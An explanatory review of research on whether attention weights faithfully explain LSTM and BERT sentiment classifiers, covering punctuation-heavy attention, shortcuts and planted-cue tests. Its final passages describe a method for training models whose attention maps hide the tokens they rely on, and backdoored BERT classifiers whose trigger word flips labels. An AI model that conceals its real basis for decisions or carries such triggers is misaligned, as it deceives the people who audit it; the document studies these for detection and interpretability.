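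This agrees with the word-only results of Jain and Wallace, who used different networks and a different test. Attention weights indicate importance fairly well when each hidden state contains one word, but much less well once an encoder has mixed the words. However, leaving out the encoder lowered accuracy in Serrano and Smith's networks with a single attention layer, from 49.1% to 45.4% on IMDB, from 62.3% to 58.2% on Yelp and from 56.6% to 50.2% on Amazon.

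## Why does attention settle on punctuation and other tokens without sentiment?

Mohankumar and colleagues tagged every token in their test sets with its part of speech and added up the attention weights for each tag. In the LSTM classifiers they trained on Yelp reviews, punctuation marks made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the attention. On Amazon reviews, they made up 10.5% of the tokens and received 34.0% of the attention. The pattern also appeared outside sentiment analysis, in a network trained to detect whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. There, punctuation received 23.0% of the attention, about twice its share of the tokens.

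If the weights didn't depend on the kind of token, punctuation would get only about 11% of the total weight, so training must have moved weight towards it. That doesn't explain how the classifier gets 95.6% of the Yelp labels right while putting a lot of weight on tokens without sentiment, or why the weight ends up on punctuation in particular, when "the" or "restaurant" expresses just as little sentiment.

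### Hidden states that resemble one another

Mohankumar and colleagues trace the problem to the hidden states, which in an LSTM tend to point in similar directions. They measure this with conicity, the average cosine similarity between a text's hidden states and their mean:

$$\mathrm{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos(h_t, \bar h), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} h_j$$

The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles, so a conicity near 1 means that all the states lie in a narrow cone. Even unrelated states have a conicity above 0, because each state is part of the mean it is compared with. If $T$ states of equal length are all at right angles to one another, their conicity is $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.23 for a 19-token sentence and 0.07 for a 179-token review. The team's random comparison vectors were close to these values, at 0.25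 on SST and 0.08 on IMDB, and had a conicity of 0.14 on Yelp and 0.13 on Amazon. The LSTMs' hidden states had a higher conicity on all four datasets, at 0.68 on SST, 0.69 on IMDB, 0.53 on Yelp and 0.50 on Amazon.

Suppose a review has three tokens whose hidden states contribute 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 to the positive score (these are the values of $\theta \cdot h_t$, before weighting). For any attention weights, the weighted sum lies between 1.9 and 2.1, and the probability of a positive label lies between 0.87 and 0.89. If the contributions are instead −3, 0 and 4, the label depends on the weights. Weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give a sum of 2.9 and a probability of 0.95, while weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a sum of −2.0 and a probability of 0.12. On this account, Jain and Wallace could shuffle the weights with so little effect because their networks were closer to the first case.

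This is a good explanation of why misplaced weight can be harmless, but the conicity figures are weaker evidence for it than they look. A state whose cosine with the mean is 0.69 is about 46 degrees from it. That is very close compared with random vectors in 256 dimensions, which are nearly always about 90 degrees apart, but it leaves plenty of room for states to differ. The prediction also depends only on how far each state extends in the direction $\theta$, while conicity averages over all directions. The same change in the weights could therefore have very different effects on the predictions of two networks with the same conicity.

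The differences between collections are also the opposite of what the conicity explanation implies. Hidden states were most alike on SST and IMDB, yet attention agreed best with gradients there. Yelp and Amazon had lower conicity, but poorer agreement and heavy attention to punctuation. Four collections are too few to establish much, especially as they differ in length and vocabulary, but something besides conicity must be affecting where the weight goes.

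Similar hidden states also can't explain the preference for punctuation. If the contributions are 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, weight on "the" is just as harmless as weight on a full stop. To explain the preference, Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may summarise the whole context instead of representing their own words. Their LSTM runs only from left to right, so only the state at the final full stop can summarise the whole sentence. Putting weight there would help if the prediction depends on such a summary.

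Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, also describe the hidden states of recurrent networks as closer to representations of the whole sequence than of the token. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) identifies the training objective as the likely cause, because it has no word-level term. The classifier is trained to get the review's label right, which doesn't require it to keep information about "dull" at that word's position.

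### Penalising similar states

If attention settles on tokens without sentiment because hidden states are too similar, making the states less similar should reduce the problem. Mohankumar and colleagues tried this in two ways. Their Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new hidden state its component along the average of the earlier ones. Their Diversity LSTM keeps the architecture unchanged but adds conicity to the training loss, multiplied by 0.5 for the review collections. Training then balances accuracy against variety among the hidden states. The results below are for the Diversity LSTM.

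Punctuation's share of the attention fell from 28.6% to 3.1% on Yelp and from 34.0% to 13.8% on Amazon. This is now much less than its share of the tokens on Yelp, but still somewhat more on Amazon. Across the four review collections, adjectives received on average 49% more attention than before.

The conicity and accuracy figures show what this cost. The last row is for a word-only network with attention.

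| | SST | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conicity, ordinary LSTM | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Conicity, LSTM with penalty | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Accuracy (%), ordinary LSTM | 81.8 | 89.5 | 95.6 | 93.7 |
| Accuracy (%), LSTM with penalty | 80.0 | 88.5 | 95.4 | 92.9 |
| Accuracy (%), word-only network | 80.1 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 87.9 |

The penalty lowers accuracy by between 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points. On SST the penalised LSTM does no better than the word-only network, and on IMDB it is only about 0.2 points ahead, so the penalty removes nearly all the accuracy the recurrent encoder added on film reviews. Someone who wants a readable classifier for film reviews might as well leave out the encoder. On Yelp and Amazon, the penalised network keeps most of the encoder's advantage, so the method works as intended there.

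They also repeated the agreement tests on the penalised network. "Selected words" are a short selection of words from which the network can still predict well. Each cell gives the result for the ordinary LSTM first and the penalised one second.

| | SST | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of attention with gradients | 0.71 → 0.83 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.55 → 0.79 | 0.43 → 0.77 |
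| Attention on selected words | 35% → 62% | 47% → 76% | 44% → 57% | 35% → 40% |
| Selected words as share of tokens | 24% → 18% | 22% → 17% | 17% → 16% | 16% → 24% |

The correlations improve on every dataset, most on Yelp and Amazon, where they had been poor. The total attention on the selected words also rises, but on Amazon this is misleading because the selection grew by half. After the penalty, the average selected word on Amazon fell from 2.1 to 1.7 times the weight it would have if attention were spread evenly. On SST, the same ratio rose from 1.5 to 3.6.

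In the penalised networks, erasing the most heavily weighted states changed the label sooner, and shuffling the weights changed the output much more. The shuffling result follows almost directly from the design, because when the hidden states point in different directions, different weights produce different sums, whichever tokens get the large weights. An attention map can be faithful only if the output is sensitive to the weights, but a network that relied on commas would be just as sensitive.

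Mohankumar and colleagues then asked fifteen computer science graduates to compare maps from the ordinary LSTM and the penalised one on 200 Yelp reviews. Three people judged each review, and the majority decided. They preferred the penalised network's map as an overall explanation in 72.3% of cases, for highlighting all the necessary words in 64.9%, and for highlighting only important words in 89.5%. The gain was largest in leaving irrelevant tokens unhighlighted, as one would expect when full stops no longer stand out. These preferences show that the new maps are more plausible, but they don't measure faithfulness.

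### Does the penalty explain the old classifier?

Training with the penalty produces a second classifier, and the new attention map describes only that classifier. A company that already uses an ordinary LSTM can't use the map to learn why its own classifier labeled a particular review negative or positive. The map may be better because the new network depends more on adjectives, or because it depends on the same evidence as before but stores it at the adjectives' positions.

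There is evidence that the penalty changes the model's calculation as well as its attention map. Jukić and colleagues applied the same penalty to a bidirectional LSTM and to DistilBERT, a small transformer, and compared four attribution methods (integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and a variant of each) that score input tokens without using the attention map. For the LSTM, the penalty raised the average Pearson correlation between methods from 0.65 to 0.90 on SST but lowered it from 0.72 to 0.64 on IMDB. If the penalty had only made an unchanged calculation easier to see, agreement between these methods would not be expected to change.

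Jukić and colleagues interpret the general improvement as a sign that entangled hidden states make both attention and the other methods unreliable. They may be right, in which case the penalty would be useful for more than attention maps. The IMDB result doesn't fit this interpretation well, although agreement there rose slightly, from 0.47 to 0.52, by Kendall's $\tau$ rather than Pearson correlation. For DistilBERT on SST, the penalty left $\tau$ at 0.15.

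The experiment still helps explain why the ordinary LSTM attends so much to punctuation. Mohankumar and colleagues changed the training only by adding a penalty, and most of the excess attention went away. Freedom to store similar summaries at every position therefore probably contributes to the problem. We learn less about what the full stops were doing in the original network, because the penalty changed the contents of all the hidden states at once.

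### Weights that signal the label

A full stop may also receive weight because the position of the weight can itself indicate the label. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*. If an attention layer put all its weight on the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one, later layers could correctly predict the label from the position of the weight, regardless of what the words meant. Bai and colleagues call this a combinatorial shortcut.

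A classifier could encode sentiment in where it places attention, for example on the first token of a positive review and the last token of a negative one. Even if the weighted sum contains no record of position, the classifier could distinguish the two cases because reviews often begin with "I" or "This" and end with a full stop. A sum close to the full stop's vector would then mean "negative". Many networks also add information about position to each token's vector. An attention map of such a classifier would show a dark "This" in one review and a dark full stop in the next, although the sentiment came from neither token.

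How could training produce something so perverse? Bai and colleagues compare it to a badly designed medical study. Uranium miners may live as long as other people because mining companies hire strong people, so comparing lifespans says little about what uranium does to health. Researchers avoid this by assigning the treatment at random. In a classifier, the attention weights are the treatment. Ideally, the later layers would learn how well each choice of tokens predicts the label, and the best explanation of a review $x$ with label $y$ would be the set of weights

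$$m^* = \arg\min_m \; \mathcal{L}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x \odot m],\, y\big)$$

Here $x \odot m$ is the text with each token's vector multiplied by its weight, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x \odot m]$ is the expected label given that weighted text, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the error. To estimate the expected label without bias, the later layers would have to be trained on weights that were independent of the text. In ordinary training, they receive only weights that the attention layer has computed from the text. If those weights differ between positive and negative reviews, the later layers can learn to use the difference to predict the label, and training then favors making the difference larger.

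### The four meaningless tokens

To see whether this happens, Bai and colleagues added the tokens A, B, C and D to every IMDB review. They allowed attention only on these four and on the review's first five tokens, but computed the weights from the whole review. They then either summed the weighted vectors or passed them through a recurrent encoder to produce the output. The four added tokens appear in every review and carry no information about the film, so an attention layer that picked out evidence should give them little or no weight.

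With the simple sum, tokens A, B, C and D together received 68.3% of the attention in positive reviews and 93.5% in negative ones. A alone received 68.0% in positive reviews but only 0.1% in negative ones, where B, C and D received 36.6%, 38.3% and 18.5%. With the recurrent encoder, the four tokens together received 17.0% in positive reviews and 85.2% in negative ones.

As an invented example, suppose the output layer has learned that A's vector adds 4 to the positive score, that B, C and D each subtract 4, and that all other tokens add nothing. With the average weights from the simple-sum network, the predicted probability that a review is positive would be 0.94 for a positive review and 0.02 for a negative one. The classifier would nearly always be right, and an attention map would show one capital letter shaded dark.

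All these figures are averages over ten training runs, and the same tokens went with the same label each time. Bai and colleagues think this consistency comes from the word vectors, which were taken from an existing collection called GloVe and stayed fixed during training. In GloVe, A is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", and the other three are slightly closer to "bad". These tiny accidental differences were apparently enough to decide which token would stand for which label.

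With the recurrent encoder, the four added tokens receive only 17.0% of the attention in positive reviews, whereas an even spread over nine tokens would give them 44%. This low share still fits the explanation, because a signal that is present for one label and mostly absent for the other is enough to tell the two apart.

The experiment shows that such shortcuts can form, but its design makes them much more likely. The first five tokens of a film review ("I saw this film last") seldom reveal the verdict. The attention layer has access to the whole review but the later layers do not, so most of the evidence can reach the output only through the weights. The figures also come from the training set, which Bai and colleagues chose to show how the networks fit their data. In an ordinary sentiment classifier, every hidden state can enter the sum, so there is much less need to pass information through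 the weights themselves.

At least one ordinary IMDB classifier did not rely on its attention weights alone to signal the label. If it had, making the weights equal would have reduced its accuracy to about 50%, but when Vashishth and colleagues did this to a trained network, accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 84.4%. A partial shortcut is still possible, with the weights carrying some of the information. A shortcut through punctuation would require punctuation marks to receive different amounts of attention in positive and negative reviews, or different marks to receive heavy weights in each. Mohankumar and colleagues' figures for punctuation can't show whether either happens, because they add up the weights over both kinds of review.

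### Breaking the code

One of the two remedies Bai and colleagues propose is random attention pretraining. They first train the later layers with random attention weights, so that these layers can't learn to use the weights as a signal. They then freeze those layers and train only the attention layer, which has to favor tokens whose content is informative to the frozen layers.

The second remedy, instance weighting, changes how much each training review counts. A review with label $y$ and attention weights $m$ counts

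$$w = \frac{P(y)}{P(y \mid m)}$$

times, where a separate classifier, trained alongside, estimates $P(y \mid m)$ from the attention weights alone. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, but 90% of the reviews with a certain pattern of weights are. Each positive review with that pattern counts $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ times, and each negative one counts $0.5/0.1 = 5$ times. A hundred such reviews, 90 positive and 10 negative, then count as 50 of each, and the pattern no longer predicts anything.

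Both remedies greatly reduced the attention to the four meaningless tokens in most settings:

| Share of attention on A–D (positive / negative reviews) | Simple sum | Recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.3% / 93.5% | 17.0% / 85.2% |
| Random attention pretraining | 6.9% / 20.6% | 2.6% / 15.7% |
| Instance weighting | 6.5% / 6.7% | 20.5% / 20.8% |

The difference between positive and negative reviews in attention to the added tokens matters more than the total attention those tokens receive. Instance weighting nearly removes this difference, even with the recurrent encoder, where a fifth of the attention still goes to the added tokens. After random pretraining, the tokens still receive much more weight in negative reviews than in positive ones, so some of the signal may have survived. Bai and colleagues report no accuracy for this experiment, but it probably fell, since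 the remedies block the only way the rest of the review could influence the label.

They also tested the remedies on a more practical problem. L2X ("learning to explain") is a network that selects a few words to explain another classifier's prediction. It learns by passing the selected words to a stand-in network, which has to reproduce the classifier's output. The score is how often the original classifier's label stays the same when padding replaces all the other words. With ten words per review on IMDB and five on Yelp, ordinary L2X scored 89.2% and 88.2%.

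When L2X also received the classifier's prediction as an input, its score fell to 48.8% on IMDB and 77.8% on Yelp, even though the prediction should have helped by identifying the label to explain. The selector now tended to choose words like "and", or the marker that replaced rare words. Training had probably produced a code between the selector and the stand-in, in which "and" might mean "negative". The original classifier had not been trained on that code, and its predictions from the selected words were no better than chance on IMDB.

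This is the most persuasive evidence for combinatorial shortcuts in Bai and colleagues' work, because the meaningless tokens were ordinary words in ordinary reviews and nobody had planted them. However, the evidence comes from a system that selects words for another classifier, and the effect appeared when the selector already had the answer.

With random pretraining, the scores rose to 97.1% and 99.0%. Instance weighting gave 94.3% on IMDB but only 87.7% on Yelp, slightly less than L2X had scored without access to the prediction. A selector that has the predicted label can pick any ten words that would produce it, and reviews usually contain some. A high score therefore shows that the selected words are sufficient for the label, but they may differ from the words that decided it when the classifier processed the whole review.

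Neither remedy works everywhere. Random pretraining wastes training on useless combinations of weights, and on images of handwritten digits it lowered the score from 94.9% to 66.3%. Bai and colleagues suggest that it does better on text because a few random words often reveal a review's sentiment, whereas little can be learned from a few random pixels. Instance weighting requires a good estimate of $P(y \mid m)$ while the attention layer is still changing. It also assumes that the text affects which weights appear only through its label, which may not be true.

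### How training links sentiment to attention

So far, the explanations concern attention that has gone wrong. But attention maps do often highlight "superb" and "dreadful", and whatever produces this should also help to explain the cases where it fails. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, worked out what gradient descent does to the scores behind the weights. They mainly studied a network without an encoder, in which a word's hidden state is simply its vector $x_e$. Each word $e$ then has two numbers that are the same in every review:

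$$p_e = \theta \cdot x_e, \qquad s_e = \frac{c \cdot x_e}{k}$$

The polarity score $p_e$ is what the word contributes towards a positive label. The attention score $s_e$ goes into the softmax, and $k$ is a scaling factor that the designer chooses. If the attention weights are $a_t$, the review's total score is $z = \sum_t a_t p_t$, and a small change in one token's attention score changes the total by

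$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_t} = a_t\,(p_t - z)$$

Raising a token's attention score raises the total only if the token is more positive than the review's weighted average. Take the positive review "Superb film." with equal weights and polarity scores of 3, 0 and 0, so that the total is 1. The derivative of the total with respect to the attention score is about 0.67 for "superb" and −0.33 for both "film" and the full stop. Training pushes the total of a positive review up, so it raises the attention score of "superb" and lowers the other two. In the negative review "Dreadful film.", with polarity scores of −3, 0 and 0, the derivatives have the opposite signs, but training pushes the total down, so the attention score of "dreadful" rises and the other two fall. Words with strong polarity therefore gain attention whichever label they support.

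In reviews that the network misclassifies, training pushes a neutral word in the other direction. Sun and Lu argue that near the end of training the pushes on neutral words roughly cancel, while those on positive and negative words keep adding up.

This requires words to have polarity scores before attention can follow them, and some evidence supports that order. *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) concludes that LSTMs with attention first learn associations between individual words from how often they occur together, and that these associations then drive the learning of attention. The paper describes this process for translation, but the process would also explain why attention and gradients often agree in ordinarily trained networks.

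### When the link fails

Training doesn't adjust the attention scores directly. It adjusts the word vectors and $c$, and the same word vectors also determine polarity. Sun and Lu derive the full rate of change:

$$\frac{ds_e}{d\tau} = \frac{1}{m k^2}\Big[\, k\,(c \cdot \theta)\,\pi_e + \lVert c \rVert^2 \rho_e + F_e \Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is training time and $m$ is the number of training reviews. $\rho_e$ adds up the pushes described above over all occurrences of the word, and it is positive for both positive and negative words. $F_e$ comes from the changes in $c$ and mostly has the same effect. The troublesome term is $\pi_e$, which adds up the word's attention weights with a plus sign in positive reviews and a minus sign in negative ones. It is positive for positive words and negative for negative words. Reviews that the network predicts badly count for more in both $\rho_e$ and $\pi_e$.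 If $c \cdot \theta$ is above zero, $\pi_e$ raises the attention scores of positive words and lowers those of negative words, and if it is below zero, $\pi_e$ does the reverse.

The scaling factor $k$ multiplies only the troublesome part. With $k = 10$, both positive and negative words on SST and IMDB generally had higher attention scores than neutral ones, as the theory predicts. With $k = 100$ on SST, positive words had lower attention scores than neutral words, so "superb" would appear paler than "film" on an attention map of that network.

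The network with $k = 100$ nevertheless labelled 81.2% of SST sentences correctly, compared with 82.2% for $k = 10$. Its attention scores all lay roughly between −0.05 and 0.10, so no word had much more than 1.2 times the weight of another. The classifier was in effect averaging the polarity scores, which were large and had the right signs. On IMDB, accuracy was about 89% for every $k$ from 10 to 10,000. Accuracy therefore does not show whether the attention scores make sense. Sun and Lu made the scores more sensible at large $k$ by adding a term to the training objective that keeps $c \cdot \theta$ small, but accuracy did not improve significantly.

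With a very small $k$ of 0.001, accuracy on both collections was about 55%, barely above chance, presumably because the attention scores were so large that nearly all the weight went to one token.

Even with a good setting, neutral words can be dark on a map of attention weights. In the SST sentence "is this progress", the network gave all three words negative attention scores, which should mean that none of them matters much. But the weights have to add up to 1, and "progress" got the largest weight because its score was the least negative. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of −2, −2 and −0.5 give the last word a weight of 0.69, just as 0, 0 and 1.5 would. Sun and Lu therefore regard the attention score as a better measure of a word's importance than the attention weight. On a map of scores, a sentence without clear sentiment would be pale throughout.

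### From neutral words to full stops

Sun and Lu's experiments hardly test whether punctuation, being neutral, gets low attention scores in a well-adjusted network without an encoder. They count a word as neutral only if its frequencies in positive and negative texts differ by fewer than five occurrences. Their neutral words must therefore be mostly rarer ones, because a full stop that occurs thousands of times will almost never meet that condition. Even if it has no connection with sentiment, chance alone produces a bigger difference.

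The theory suggests that a slight imbalance between positive and negative reviews could matter for very frequent tokens. At the start of training, all weights in a review are about equal and all reviews count equally, so for reviews of similar length $\pi_e$ is roughly proportional to the difference between the word's frequencies in positive and negative reviews. The same sum also pushes the word's polarity score. Suppose the full stop occurs 10,500 times in positive reviews and 9,500 times in negative ones, while "superb" occurs 300 and 50 times. The full stop's polarity score then gets a larger initial push than that of "superb" (1,000 against 250), although "superb" is much better evidence of sentiment.

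*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) proves that after a single training step, the tokens' vectors align with the output vector in proportion to their frequencies. More frequent tokens also receive higher attention scores. This early advantage may not last until the end of training, since later steps can correct it.

In an LSTM, the full stop's hidden state can carry sentiment. If it summarises the sentence, its polarity score is strongly positive after "a superb film" and strongly negative after "a dreadful film". The formula $a_t(p_t - z)$ applies to hidden states as well as words, so training would raise the full stop's attention score in both sentences, for the same reason that it raises the scores of "superb" and "dreadful" in a network without an encoder. The attention layer can also single out the full stop easily, because its input vector is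 the same in every review. This would explain both the weight on punctuation and the good predictions without a shortcut or defect.

A direct test would compare punctuation's share of the attention in networks with and without an encoder. Mohankumar and colleagues trained both kinds, but they give the share only for the LSTMs. Their penalty is the nearest substitute, because it discourages the network from keeping a similar summary at every position. With the penalty, punctuation's share dropped to 3.1% on Yelp, as one would expect if the full stops had been attracting weight as summaries. On Amazon, 13.8% of the attention stayed on punctuation, so summaries may not be the full explanation.

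## When a surface cue decides the label, does attention reveal it?

In Mohankumar and colleagues' Amazon classifier, punctuation received more than three times its share of the attention, but nobody knows how much it influenced the labels. The influence of almost any token in an ordinary review is similarly unknown. Positive and negative reviews can differ in vocabulary, punctuation and length at the same time, so a classifier can get the label right in many ways, and the tools for identifying which one it uses may contradict each other. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows an SST sentence that contains the name "eastwood". One attribution method gives the name the highest score in the sentence, two give it the lowest, and a fourth puts it in the middle. A developer who suspects that the classifier relies on famous names can't tell from these scores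 whether it does.

Asking people to mark the important words doesn't show which words a classifier uses either, because people mark what would convince a person. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of attribution methods, recommends planted cues for this reason. Experimenters insert a surface cue that predicts the label, train a classifier on the altered texts, and check whether an explanation points to the cue.

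The cleanest version of the experiment assigns labels by coin toss before inserting the cue, so that nothing else in a new review can predict its label. High accuracy then shows that the classifier uses the cue. If swapping the cue for its opposite would change the prediction in a share $q$ of the reviews, the predictions in the remaining reviews ignore the cue and are right only half the time. Accuracy can therefore be at most $q + (1-q)/2$, so a classifier with 97% accuracy must depend on the cue in at least 94% of reviews.

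### Beer reviews labelled by "a" and "the"

Zhou and colleagues did this with 12,000 BeerAdvocate reviews, using 10,000 for training and 1,000 for the final test. They gave each review a random label, so the reviewer's opinion of the beer no longer predicted the label. They then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in reviews labelled negative. For example, the invented sentence "The head is thin and the taste has a sour edge" would become "The head is thin and the taste has the sour edge" under a positive label and "A head is thin and a taste has a sour edge" under a negative one.

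Their network was a bidirectional LSTM with one attention layer, much like Wiegreffe and Pinter's, and it labelled over 97% of the test reviews correctly. Since the articles alone determined the labels, Zhou and colleagues argued that a valid explanation should give them nearly all the attention. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. In the reviews the team plotted, the weights on articles did not stand out or were only a little higher than those on neighbouring words.

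The average over 11 training runs was 10.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the first run was not unusual. An average article received 1.3 times the weight it would have had under an even spread. In the Amazon classifier, which had no planted cue, the ratio for punctuation was 3.2. The networks and texts differ, but anyone using these ratios to find surface cues would have suspected the Amazon full stops far more than the articles that decided nearly every label here.

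### When only half of the articles count

In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues split each review at its midpoint. The articles in one half matched the random label as before. For the other half, they picked "a" or "the" at random, regardless of the label, and changed all the articles to that word. The first half was predictive in one dataset (CN), and the second half was predictive in another (NC). All the networks again exceeded 97% accuracy, so they had learned which half to use.

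The table gives the articles' share of the words, then the mean and standard deviation of their share of the attention over 11 runs. The first row repeats the result of the first experiment:

| Articles | Share of words | Mean share of attention | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all predictive | 7.9% | 10.3% | 2.4 |
| CN, predictive (first half) | 4.1% | 15.9% | 25.7 |
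| CN, non-predictive (second half) | 3.8% | 5.9% | 4.0 |
| NC, predictive (second half) | 3.8% | 12.0% | 8.4 |
| NC, non-predictive (first half) | 4.1% | 12.6% | 9.3 |

The 15.9% for CN, almost four times the articles' share of the words, looks like partial success, but most runs were below that mean and one or a few were far above it. The standard deviation of 25.7 would otherwise be impossible, because a share of attention can't be negative. Zhou and colleagues describe a run of the high kind. Their first CN network concentrated its attention on the predictive articles, but this pattern did not persist when they trained the network ten more times. If the first run had put 93% of its attention on those articles and the other ten about 8% each, the mean would be about 16% and the standard deviation about 26 points. Other combinations would also fit, but the runs could not all have been close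 to 15.9%.

A developer normally trains a classifier once. Depending on chance, the attention map from that run could have shown the cue almost perfectly or hidden it, with accuracy above 97% in both cases. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention on SST was quite stable across random starting values, so this instability doesn't affect every dataset. Still, it makes one convincing map weak evidence of how the same design will behave after retraining.

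In the NC networks, articles that did not predict the label received as much attention, relative to their frequency, as those that determined it. A reader who noticed that articles were highlighted would have found the right kind of word, but half of the highlighted articles would have been irrelevant.

### How the label can depend on words with little weight

Wiegreffe and Pinter had to train an LSTM specially to make it predict well while attending to unhelpful words. In the beer reviews, ordinary training produced much the same result, probably because the encoder mixes each word with its context. Every hidden state can therefore carry information about the articles, which only has to distinguish two possibilities. The attention layer can then put its weight on "head" or "sour" or a comma and still pass on the article's identity. In the NC networks, even the hidden state at a non-predictive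 article may contain information about the predictive one.

A network could also give the articles little weight without moving any information, because the attention map leaves out the factor $\theta \cdot h_t$, which can be large where the weight is small. Suppose a word-only network spreads its attention evenly, so the articles get 7.9% of it, and $\theta \cdot h_t$ is 50 at "the", −50 at "a" and 0 everywhere else. The sum is then 3.95 or −3.95, and the probability of a positive label is 0.98 or 0.02. The network would be almost perfectly accurate even though its attention map would be uniform.

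So the experiment shows that someone who reads the shading as a ranking of words will be misled about a classifier whose real basis is known, but it does not show that the attention layer ignored the cue. The first result is the important one for developers, because they read the maps this way. The design may exaggerate how often this happens. Nearly every article in the first dataset repeats the same cue, which makes it unusually easy for an encoder to spread, while the evidence in a real review is more varied. Training the same classifier without its encoder would help to show whether the attention layer ignored the cue or the encoder spread it.

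People can also produce the mismatch on purpose. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes a training method that keeps attention away from chosen tokens while the model continues to rely on them. The method worked for several kinds of model, including BERT, and people found the resulting attention maps more believable as explanations. A classifier can therefore give little weight to a word like "she" and still use gender to decide the label.

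### Selecting words instead of weighting them

Zhou and colleagues gave the same beer reviews to two rationale models. A rationale model has a selector, which picks some of the words, and a classifier, which receives only those. One model was trained with reinforcement learning, and the other with a smooth approximation to the yes-or-no choice of each word. Training penalised both for selecting more or fewer words than a target share, which the team set at five levels between 7% and 15%.

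When every article predicted the label, the selections were close to the best possible. At low targets nearly all the selected words were articles, and at high targets nearly all the articles were selected. The one exception was the smooth model at the lowest target, which tended to pick the first few words of a review. Its accuracy still stayed above 97%, because those words included some articles and a single article is enough to reveal the label.

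The difference from attention probably comes from the order of the steps. In a rationale model, selection happens before the classifier processes the text, so an unselected "the" can't leave a trace in a neighbour's hidden state. In the attention network, the encoder mixes the words first and the weighting comes afterwards. (A selector could still signal the label through its choice of words, like the one in Bai and colleagues' L2X experiment that picked "and", but Zhou and colleagues saw no sign of this.)

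Selection did worse when only half of the articles were predictive. The models still selected almost only articles, but they left out some predictive ones and included non-predictive ones, especially the model trained by reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues consider selecting a non-predictive article more misleading than selecting an ordinary word, because the article looks like part of the cue. They advise developers to test an explanation method on a network with a known cue before using it on a real one.

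### Planted cues in a real sentiment task

The beer networks had no sentiment to learn, so the cue certainly decided the label, but the task was artificial. Bastings and colleagues kept the original task in three datasets, including SST and IMDB, and added 20% more examples to each. Each added example was a copy of an existing text with made-up tokens inserted at random positions and a label determined by those tokens. In the simplest of the three kinds of cue, a single token gives the label. In the second, that token counts only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens gives the label, and neither token predicts it on its own.

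The last two imitate cues that occur in practice. Earlier researchers had found that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of a review that contains a rating such as "7 / 10". The "7" means little without the "10", and their order matters.

Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the planted tokens. On test sets in which every text contained a cue, LSTMs and BERT models trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% of the labels right, while models trained only on the original data got 50%. On ordinary SST sentences, the cue lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points, so the usual test score would not have shown that the models relied on it.

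Attention was not among the methods that Bastings and colleagues tested. They mention it only when they discuss earlier research, some of which had found that it has weak predictive power. Their results still matter for the dispute about attention, because they test the measures that others have used to judge it. The table shows what share of the planted tokens each method placed at the top of its ranking on SST, for the LSTM first and BERT second:

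| | One token | Token that needs a second | Two tokens in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.50 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 1.00 |
| Gradient times word vector | 1.00 / 0.29 | 0.76 / 0.58 | 0.92 / 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 / 0.71 | 0.87 / 0.58 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.77 |

LIME repeatedly hides random subsets of a text's words and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. The LIME figures here are based on 3,000 such variations per text. The integrated gradients figures use a baseline of "unknown word" vectors for the LSTM and mask vectors for BERT.

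For an LSTM, every method finds single-token cues, but the length of the gradient finds only about half of the tokens in two-token cues. For BERT, the gradient's length is nearly perfect, scoring 0.99. Multiplying the gradient by the word's vector gives far worse results, and averaging the gradient's components instead of measuring its length lowers the score to about 0.4.

Jain and Wallace used gradients, computed with the attention weights held fixed, as one of their standards for judging attention in LSTMs. Sentiment often depends on combinations such as "not good", and if gradients miss half of a two-token cue in an LSTM, some of the disagreement Jain and Wallace found may come from errors in the gradients. That possibility is a reason to trust tests with a known answer over tests of agreement, though attention still failed on the much simpler cue in the beer reviews. The scores in the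 table come from one training run per model, and given the spread that Zhou and colleagues found for attention, repeated runs would be useful here too.

### Trigger words that attract attention

Attention does expose some planted cues. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) examined sentiment classifiers trained on tampered data to give the wrong label whenever a particular neutral word, the trigger, appeared. In one example, the classifier correctly labels a review praising "brilliant over-acting" as positive, but labels it negative when "Entirely" is added at the front. On SST, the trigger produced the wrong label in 99.99% of cases, while accuracy on ordinary sentences was 93.5%, the same as for clean models.

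Their BERT models had 12 layers of 8 attention heads. In some heads, most tokens in a sentence put their largest weight on one and the same token, such as "brilliant" or a full stop. When the trigger appeared, many of these heads switched to it. The shares of models with at least one such switch on SST were:

| Original focus of the head | Tampered models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly positive or negative word | 74% | 16% |
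| Comma, full stop or special marker | 80% | 1% |
| Any other token | 81% | 28% |

The results for IMDB, Yelp and Amazon were similar. But a model counted even if only one of its 96 heads switched, and Lyu and colleagues knew which word to look for. On IMDB, an average of about 26 heads per tampered model switched, assuming no head was counted twice, so a reader who printed one head at random would most likely have missed the trigger. Zhou and colleagues set a much stricter standard, requiring nearly all the weight of a single attention layer to fall on the cue.

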